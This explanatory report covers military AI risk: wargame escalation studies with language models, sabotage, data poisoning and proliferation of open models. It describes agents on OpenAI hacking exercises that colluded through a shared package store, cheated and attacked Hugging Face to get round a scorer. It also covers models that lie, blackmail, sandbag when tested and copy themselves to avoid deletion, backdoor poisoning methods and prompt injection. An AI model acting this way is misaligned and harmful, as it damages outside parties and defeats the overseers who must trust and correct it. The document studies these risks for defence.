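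All five models showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even from the neutral start. They tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Some models justified their actions by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones, and that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and o1. AI companies have since replaced all of these models. Rivera and colleagues also warned that their prompts probably affected the outcome.

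Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used later models and matched them against models from other developers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To model accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one, and only that player knew it was unintended.

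The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation or went beyond it.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on very few games. Each model played 12 games against the others and both sides of one game against itself, so a single appearance changes a model's percentage by about 7 points. The averages also obscure differences between games with and without deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of this difference.

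Threats in these games led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. No player chose any of the eight options that involved concessions or surrender, even when losing. Players sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest move any of them made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models able to escalate but not to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because every game had a winner.

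In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced. On turn 19, with GPT-5.2 close to defeat, Gemini reasonably predicted from this record that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. But GPT-5.2 chose a wide nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned that into all-out war. Payne's main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to this rule, although some footnotes describe them as the model's own choice. If the rule was responsible, its effect depended heavily on timing, since the same random step would have done far less damage in the first week of the crisis.

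### Separating interaction from temperament

A model that escalates in a simulation may be reacting to its opponent, or it may be aggressive whatever the opponent does. Asking models single questions, with no opponent, helps to distinguish the two. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at CSIS and the company Scale AI collected such answers for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the wording and the country being advised. They put every version to each of eight models five times, producing 380,560 responses.

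In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

A rate of 1.9 percent looks tiny beside the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's games, but a game contains many decisions. His games with deadlines lasted about 11 turns on average. At 1.9 percent per turn, a player would use nuclear weapons in

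1 − 0.981¹¹ ≈ 19 percent

of such games without any interaction at all. Repetition thus accounts for part of the gap. Interaction may account for much of the rest, but the studies also used different scenarios, options and, except for GPT-5.2, different models. A cleaner experiment would play each model against a live opponent and also against a script that never escalates.

Models' inconsistent answers also make such encounters hard to predict. Jensen and colleagues found that five runs of the same escalation question all produced the same answer only 43 percent of the time. A military that tried a model once in a given crisis would learn little about what the model would do the next time, and the opposing military would learn even less.

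These experiments do not measure the chance of a real war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to influence a crisis by shaping the advice that leaders receive. Researchers who use these games to test theories of international relations make modest claims for them. For instance, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not treat the models' behaviour as directly representing how states behave. The experiments are still good evidence that testing one model in isolation can miss what happens when several interact.

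### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a far larger group of AI agents interacted in a way that nobody had planned. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to examine the records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The exercises' designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of them were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July one of them turned part of the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files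 there, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The store was never designed to keep its users apart, so its failure to do so was not a malfunction. OpenAI had assumed that the agents would not interact, but 1,200 agents make 719,400 possible pairs.

The agents soon divided up the work. One became an organiser and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting each other, with mixed success. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise, because the results would help the rest. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A lone agent would gain nothing from an experiment that ended its own run. METR concluded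 that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They took part because they expected it to help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Their main aim in attacking an outside company was to find out how ExploitGym scored its exercises. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to get around that check. Agents that had concluded the check existed told newcomers about it as fact, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

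Activity fell sharply early on 12 July when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

The agents also broke their instructions individually, so this was not purely an emergent effect, but it shows that a shared channel can turn many separate attempts at cheating into an organised campaign within three days. METR's account is limited because its investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators also did not examine whether the episode was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI researchers told them that models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

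The incident is weak evidence about military systems. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. They faced the same scorer, so they benefited from cooperating. The weapons of opposing armies come from different makers and have opposing purposes. A hacking exercise also rewards the skills needed to attack a company. An armed force's own agents are a closer comparison. If many of the agents in the Pentagon's planned battle-management network run on one model and share a data store, a false belief or a bad plan could spread among them in much the same way. Their operators would need to test whether the agents can reach each other by unintended routes. OpenAI learned of such a route only after its agents had found it.

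## Sabotage

A saboteur secretly corrupts a system so that it fails when its owner relies on it. The owner, unaware of the damage, goes on trusting the system. An air raid may do more damage, but the owner knows about it at once and can send for replacements. Sabotage also differs from spying, since a spy who copies a weapon's design leaves the weapon in working order.

Espionage and sabotage in computer networks both begin with an intrusion. An intruder who can read a file can often change it too, so a government that finds a foreign program in its network may not know whether the program was meant for spying or sabotage.

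Tricks that deceive a system from outside are harder to classify. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box to approach a robot did not sabotage it, because they changed nothing inside it. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a commentary by Paul Scharre, warns of prompt injection, in which an enemy manipulates a language model through text that it reads. The model's weights stay the same, yet it may follow the enemy's instructions instead of its operators'. That is close enough to sabotage to be called sabotage, whereas false data that only hides a tank from the model is closer to camouflage.

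### Why sabotage looks like a fault

A careful saboteur causes failures that look like ordinary breakdowns. Suppose a hypothetical plant loses an average of ten machines a month to wear. A saboteur who breaks three more brings the total in a typical month to 13, but chance alone would produce at least 13 failures in about one month in five. If he breaks ten more, the total is 20, and chance alone would produce at least that many in roughly one month in 300. Even then, the engineers may reasonably suspect a bad batch of parts before they suspect sabotage.

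A new system, such as the autopilot that crashed the YFQ-42A combat drone, has no record of how often it normally fails. An armed force that fields the newest technology will therefore often have to investigate failures without a baseline for comparison. This gives saboteurs an advantage, particularly against the most advanced military.

An accident could also be mistaken for a deliberate attack. Danzig described such a scenario to ChinaTalk while discussing his 2025 RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security*. Two rivals each build AI that can attack software, and one of them suffers a cyberattack in which AI played a part. Its officials cannot tell whether the other side's system malfunctioned, escaped as a virus might escape from a laboratory, or carried out an order.

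### Stuxnet

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had reached the industrial controllers of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It damaged the centrifuges by changing their speed, and operators saw them failing while the program fed normal readings to the control room. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

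In an earlier attempt to corrupt Iran's equipment, somebody tampered with frequency converters that the country bought, according to the slides *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2015). These devices control the speed of electric motors. A buyer who inspects such a part for ordinary defects may well miss a deliberate one, and the seller may not know about it if the tampering happened further up the supply chain.

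Stuxnet also escaped its makers' control. According to CNAS, it infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards, including a built-in expiry date, prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and did $10 billion of damage around the world. A state that sabotages an enemy can therefore lose control of its own weapon. In these two cases, the collateral damage depended largely on how carefully the builders had limited what the program would do on the wrong computer.

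Few operations have come close to Stuxnet's precision. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and that the greatest constraint has been a shortage of human experts. He expects AI to ease that shortage. If he is right, successful sabotage may not stay as rare as it has been.

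### Dependence gives saboteurs more to corrupt

Danzig's warning about superiority grew partly out of his work on computer networks. Danzig (2014), in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, argued that the features that make digital systems powerful also make them insecure. The executive summary, which Just Security reprinted, works through them:

- Communication lets people collaborate, and it gives intruders a way in.
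- Concentrating data makes work more efficient, and it increases what one successful attack can steal or corrupt.
- Complexity adds capability, but it also creates flaws and makes intrusions harder to see.
- Flexible systems respond readily to instructions, so a small change can subvert them.
- Giving users direct access to data removes the human approvals that once acted as a safeguard.

He expected protection to lag, because adversaries adapt to each defence and users tend to buy less security than they could. He also thought that two-thirds of a century of dominance had left Americans badly prepared for technologies they would not dominate.

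Under its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to make every component of its force "AI-first" (CNAS 2026), and China's armed forces are also looking to build language models into their command and intelligence systems. The more a force depends on AI, the more an enemy gains by sabotaging it, even if the technology becomes no easier to corrupt. The risk also depends on whether units share a model. If an enemy has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any given model before a war, a force that relies on one model has a 10 percent chance of all its units failing together. If the force divides its units equally among four unrelated models, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000. The chance of losing at least a quarter of the force rises to 34 percent, but most commanders would prefer that to a 10 percent chance of losing everything.

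This calculation assumes that the four models fail independently. Models trained on the same web pages may be corrupted in the same way and fail together, as the safety devices at Goldsboro did. The eight companies that may now supply frontier models to the Pentagon's most secret networks could therefore provide less protection than eight independent suppliers would.

Armies depend on digital systems despite the risk of sabotage because an army without them would be easy to defeat. In 2014 Danzig proposed giving up some of the benefits of digital technology in the few systems that national security depends on most, for example by stripping them down so that they do less and have fewer flaws. Experts disagree about whether AI will help more in the long run with repairing software or with attacking it, but by 2025 Danzig was urging the United States to move quickly so that it could repair its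 own systems first. This is a good argument for using AI quickly to defend networks, but not for fielding an untested targeting model, which gives an enemy something new to corrupt.

Danzig thought the computerized warning and command systems that nuclear deterrence depends on should be off limits to sabotage. If rivals break into them, he wrote, mutually assured destruction (MAD) becomes "mutually unassured destruction" (MUD). A country that doubts its own missiles will respond to orders may panic and fire first, so successful sabotage could leave the saboteur in more danger than before.

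### Ways to corrupt a model

An enemy could corrupt an AI model at several points before a soldier uses it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. They then refine the models on smaller sets of examples, some of which come from outside contractors. Someone with access to the finished weights can alter them by training the model a little further. The software and chips that run the model come from other suppliers, any of whom could deliver a corrupted part.

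Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training examples. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, so ordinary tests will probably reveal it. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the saboteur wants.

Tests for accidental failures do not work well against a backdoor, even with enough trials to satisfy the rule of three, because the enemy chooses when the trigger appears in real use. A model could pass 300,000 trials without a failure and still fail every time on the first day of a war. Testers also have almost no chance of guessing the trigger, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases and the trigger need not be a phrase at all.

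The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that such backdoors require protections beyond ordinary data security. It also advises organisations to "know your supplier" by checking the security practices of every company in their AI supply chain. These checks could catch a careless contractor, but they offer little protection against data from an anonymous web page.

### How few documents are enough

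In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a saboteur needs roughly the same number of poisoned training samples to attack a large model as a small one. Researchers had assumed that the saboteur must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have protected the largest models because they learn from so much of it. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

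The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger, then random gibberish. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, training 72 models in all. An attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. The last column of this table shows how many documents of the same average length the saboteur would have needed to reach 0.1 percent of the text, the share used in an earlier experiment.

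| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

One person could write 250 documents. The experiment did not address how to get them into a developer's training set, but the paper cites earlier work suggesting that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia.

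A saboteur would gain little by making a model produce gibberish, since a headquarters would notice it immediately. In another experiment, closer to what a saboteur would want, Souly and colleagues took a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained it further to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Once again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The corrupted model did about as well as a clean one on standard tests of ability.

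The results have important limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the long safety training that companies give a new model before release. A backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened when they kept training the model on only clean text. They also tested only simple behaviours. Teaching a model to misidentify one type of ship in one strait might take many more than 250 documents, but nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

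The saboteur has to act first, which gives defenders one advantage. Once the poisoned text is in the data, the developer can search the data and the finished model for it. This favours developers who keep good records and have time to look. A military that deploys each new model within 30 days of release has very little time, and it depends on a search that somebody else may not have done.

### A model that works against its operators

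A model might also work against its operators even if no enemy has corrupted it. According to CNAS, AI systems in tests have lied, tried to blackmail users, tampered with files, deliberately performed badly and tried to copy themselves secretly to avoid deletion. Scharre calls such scheming "a new kind of insider threat" for militaries.

The comparison is useful because a disloyal clerk and a scheming model both misuse access they were given. Restricting that access and watching for odd behaviour should help against either. But unlike a clerk, a model has no debts or foreign contacts for a security service to look into, and thousands of copies of it may have the same fault.

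A model can disobey without scheming. Scharre also mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent rapidly deleted her inbox and ignored her requests to stop. The agent hid nothing, and the simplest explanation is an accident. A model that performs badly only when it detects a test is more worrying, because its errors depend on whether anyone is checking.

To classify the event, a military needs to know whether a person planted the behaviour. It does not need to settle the difficult question of whether such a model intends anything. If an enemy or an insider planted the behaviour, it is sabotage. If it came out of training and nobody wanted it, it belongs with the other ways a state can lose control of its own technology, and threatening a foreign government will not prevent it. The two cases could look identical from outside. Investigators who find a backdoor in a model may be able to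 trace it to particular documents, but they will find no culprit if the model learned to mislead its operators by itself.

### A supplier that restricts military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. As CNAS described the positions in March, the Pentagon believed it needed the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of mass surveillance of Americans and of autonomous weapons that would choose whom to kill.

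A model that refuses an order during an operation has failed when its commander relied on it, which meets half of the definition of sabotage. A supplier that states the model's limits in advance does not meet the other half, because it has not corrupted or hidden anything, and the buyer can test the limits, negotiate over them or go elsewhere. A company would commit sabotage if it agreed to unrestricted use and then secretly made its model perform worse on missions the company disliked. An unclear contract falls somewhere in between, because the two sides can honestly disagree about what the supplier promised.

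The Pentagon can still reasonably object to relying on one company's model, because this gives the company some power over military operations even if it acts openly and in good faith. Anthropic is also worried about control, since a company that hands over a model without conditions can no longer influence how it is used. Danzig anticipated both concerns in the 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He could not imagine leaving the power of a superintelligence to the leaders of private AI companies. But he also argued that a company that works closely with the Pentagon can ask for reassurance about how the military will use a model, whereas one that sells at arm's length cannot see what happens afterwards. He admitted that he had no satisfying answer to the question of who would constrain the government.

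Scharre does not fully side with either party. He wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but he blames the delay on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, and calls it a fallacy that ethical concerns are holding the Pentagon back. If he is right, removing a supplier's restrictions would do little to speed up adoption.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists see sabotage as a way to keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. The argument has four premises:

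1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could threaten the survival of every other state.
2. If that state lost control of its AI in the rush, it would endanger everyone as well. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.
3. Large AI projects are easy to sabotage, by means that range from covertly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre.
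4. Because every leading state knows this, none will dare to make the attempt.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They repeat Danzig's line that "superiority is not synonymous with security", and expect that leaders who fear defeat may accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. In 1945, by comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

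The inequality for deterrence shows how much the fourth premise demands. Let d be the chance that a rival detects the project in time, and k the chance that its sabotage then works. The project succeeds with probability 1 − dk. A state that would gain G from success and lose L from failure is deterred only if

dk > G/(G + L)

With the earlier values of 60 for G and 40 for L, dk has to exceed 0.6. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, the rival must detect more than two projects in three. But under the first premise, the prize is world dominance. If G is 960 and L is still 40, dk has to exceed 0.96, and even certain detection is not enough at that success rate. L is also much smaller than in nuclear deterrence, because a state whose training run is ruined loses money and time, whereas a nuclear strike would destroy its cities. MAIM is thus least reliable when the prize is largest, unless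 leaders are so afraid of losing control that they value the prize less.

Training takes months, so a rival can try to sabotage it more than once. Five attempts with a 50 percent chance each would stop the project 97 percent of the time if they were independent, but the first would probably alert the project's guards and make the others harder.

The third premise is also weaker than it looks. Sulmeyer finds that cyber operations have mostly disappointed strategists, which suggests that covert sabotage would not be easy, although AI may change that. Bombing a data centre is more certain to work, but it is an act of war against a country that may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Because the United States held back against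 a much weaker opponent, a stronger one may not take its threats of sabotage seriously.

Detecting a rival's progress may also be difficult. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* presents MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI, but notes that inspectors of nuclear weapons could rely on physical measurements, such as neutron readings that distinguished one Soviet missile from another. AI has no equivalent, and a satellite can show a large data centre without showing what it is training. Danzig doubts there will be a clear moment to watch for, because he expects AI to advance quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. A rival would then have to decide which of many gradual improvements justified an attack.

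Hendrycks and colleagues foresee part of this. They recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. They classify setting thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked problems", which need constant adjustment and have no final solution. They also argue that the alternatives are worse. In their view, a voluntary halt would fail because nobody could verify it, and an American project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke the sabotage that MAIM threatens. The argument against an American monopoly is persuasive. The objection to a voluntary halt applies to MAIM as well, since a state that cannot verify a halt will also struggle to know when to attack.

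The need for secrecy also makes sabotage hard to use as a deterrent. Danzig suggested to ChinaTalk that a country could deter attacks by embedding hidden flaws in its opponents' software. The threat can deter opponents only if they know about it, but opponents who learn where the flaws are will remove them. So a government can only hint at what it has planted, and its rival may not believe the hint.

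If rivals do believe it, they have a new reason to suspect an enemy whenever an AI project goes wrong. METR could not explain why so many agents stopped at once during the attack on Hugging Face, even with access to OpenAI's records. Under MAIM, the general staff of a nuclear-armed state might have to interpret a failure like that within hours, while believing that a rival had the means and motive to cause it.

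## Proliferation

A government that cannot reliably stop a rival's project, through sabotage or otherwise, has to expect that others will eventually acquire the technology it develops. This can happen in several ways.

| Route | How the technology moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent invention | Somebody else solves the same problem | British and German engineers each developed a jet engine in the 1930s |
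| Theft | A spy or hacker takes designs or files | The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb |
| Copying | Engineers imitate what they can observe or buy | Germany built big-gun battleships after Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906 |
| Capture | A working example falls into foreign hands | Soviet engineers took apart American B-29 bombers that had landed on their territory, and built the Tu-4 |
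| Sale | The owner supplies it for money or influence | Turkey sold armed TB2 drones to Ukraine and Azerbaijan |
| Leak | Somebody publishes it without permission | A group called the Shadow Brokers put American hacking tools online in 2017 |
| Open release | The owner publishes it on purpose | Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its Kimi models |

An inventor decides whether to sell or publish a technology and can guard it against theft, but has almost no influence over whether others invent it independently. A successful demonstration may even speed up independent invention by showing everyone else that the problem can be solved.

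### How quickly and how widely technology spreads

Danzig claims that proliferation almost always follows soon after innovation. The early history of the atomic bomb supports this claim. The United States first tested one on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

Software can spread much faster. EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and most experts attribute it to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Four weeks later WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files for ransom, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June Russia's NotPetya used the same tool. Because the code was public, the builders of both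 programs did not have to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it.

The later history of the bomb supports Danzig's claim much less. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, but more than 80 years after the first test only nine states have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Most countries that could have built the bomb never did, though one determined rival caught up quickly. Danzig's wording describes how soon the first rival copies a weapon better than it describes how widely the weapon spreads, and for accidents the number of owners matters at least as much as the date of the first copy.

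### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that catching up by using the leader's research is not as cheap for a rising country as many political scientists have assumed. It has become much harder because weapons have become so much more complex. Germany managed to build battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American stealth fighters.

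Andrea and Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that stolen designs leave out much of what a manufacturer needs. The missing part is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and never fully write down, and in a modern weapons programme it is divided among thousands of people. An impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly wrong cooling hole can destroy an engine. The Gillis chose to study China partly because its enormous foreign trade and investment and its large-scale spying should have made it an easy case for the view that military technology is easy to copy. By their account, China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

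Political scientists objected that a state can succeed at imitation if it wants to badly enough. Mauro Gilli answered that gaining practice takes years, however strong the political will. But a slow imitator can still become formidable. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbed foreign technology, but agrees that advanced systems are difficult to copy.

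The Gillis' view of drones has held up less well. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said that earlier fears of drones spreading quickly and widely looked "surreal", since reliable drones were hard to build and basic countermeasures could defeat them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports 5 drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. A cheap drone with a small bomb is a simple machine, so these attacks do not refute the argument about complexity, but they show how a forecast can fail when the version that spreads is cruder than the one experts were watching.

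An AI model is extremely complex, but anyone who obtains its weights has an exact working copy and needs none of the tacit knowledge that went into training it. The Gillis' argument applies better to a country that wants to train the next model itself.

### How far open models trail the leaders

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Researchers usually measure how fast AI spreads by the age of the closed models that the best open ones can match. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has done this for an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open models took to reach earlier leading scores. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American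 chips* compares Chinese models, most of them open, with American ones.

| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models on a combined index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | China's best models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
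| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as of 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on the same date | 177 days |

Epoch AI's figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. They resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

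Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. Results on practical work also suggest a larger gap. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports an independent test of tasks in fields such as finance and law, in which Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12 percent and the open DeepSeek 4.1 Flash completed 5.4 percent.

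The estimates also differ on the trend. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between 2023 and October 2025, so by its measure the gap has widened slightly. In hacking, AISI found that the gap narrowed from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late 2026 that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter American chip rules and better defences against copying.

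That copying is mostly distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

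Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer only what those answers contain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target on 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which contained little about advanced hacking because Claude's filters block such requests. If that is right, a company's safeguards can slow the spread of a dangerous skill as well as its misuse. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking.

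Governments can also try to stop proliferation through open release. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models above certain thresholds. These thresholds include a size of two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The draft also covers AI agents for national defence. The ministry cited the danger that armed groups or criminals might use such models against critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*).

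The draft would exempt technology already in the public domain and offer streamlined licences for open-source exports, so it may change little. Companies had to start registering planned exports immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, for anyone to download, and no later rule can recall the downloaded copies.

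### From a model to a military capability

To turn a downloaded model into a military capability, a country still needs chips to run it, data from its own equipment, and an organisation that knows how to use the results.

Almost any government can afford the chips to run a single copy. According to CafeF, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a download of about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialised Nvidia processors. Running a model for a whole army is much harder. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A chip shortage may therefore limit how many military units can use a model, and how quickly a country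 can train its own, more than it limits access to the model.

Data is another barrier. The public web contains few recordings from any particular navy's sonar or army's radar, so each force has to collect and label its own. This slows latecomers, but a force that skips this step can still deploy the system, and the model will then operate in conditions unlike those in its training data.

Skilled organisations probably take the longest to acquire. In June 2026 a US Air Force analyst argued that China had wrongly attributed the success of American stealth to technology, and that the Americans had succeeded by treating stealth as one part of a larger air campaign (Military Times, *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons*, 2026). As an American officer, he has only a partial view of what Chinese planners think and some interest in praising his own service, but the distinction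 between owning an aircraft and knowing how to use it is sound.

People can carry this knowledge from one war to another. Kempkey et al. mention reports that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. In war, such fighters learn how to get around countermeasures and fit a new weapon into existing tactics, skills that a manual cannot fully teach. Kempkey et al. find that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far.

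Hacking needs much less of this preparation. The target supplies the computers, and the model can do much of the expert's work. In another part of the joint test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model needed somebody to give it initial access, and the network had no active defenders. Even so, the testing institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that running DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, for a full-length attempt at the same attack would cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

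Open models trail the best closed models by months, and for most weapons a competitor would need at least that long to field something comparable. In hacking, the delay may be little longer than that. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards.

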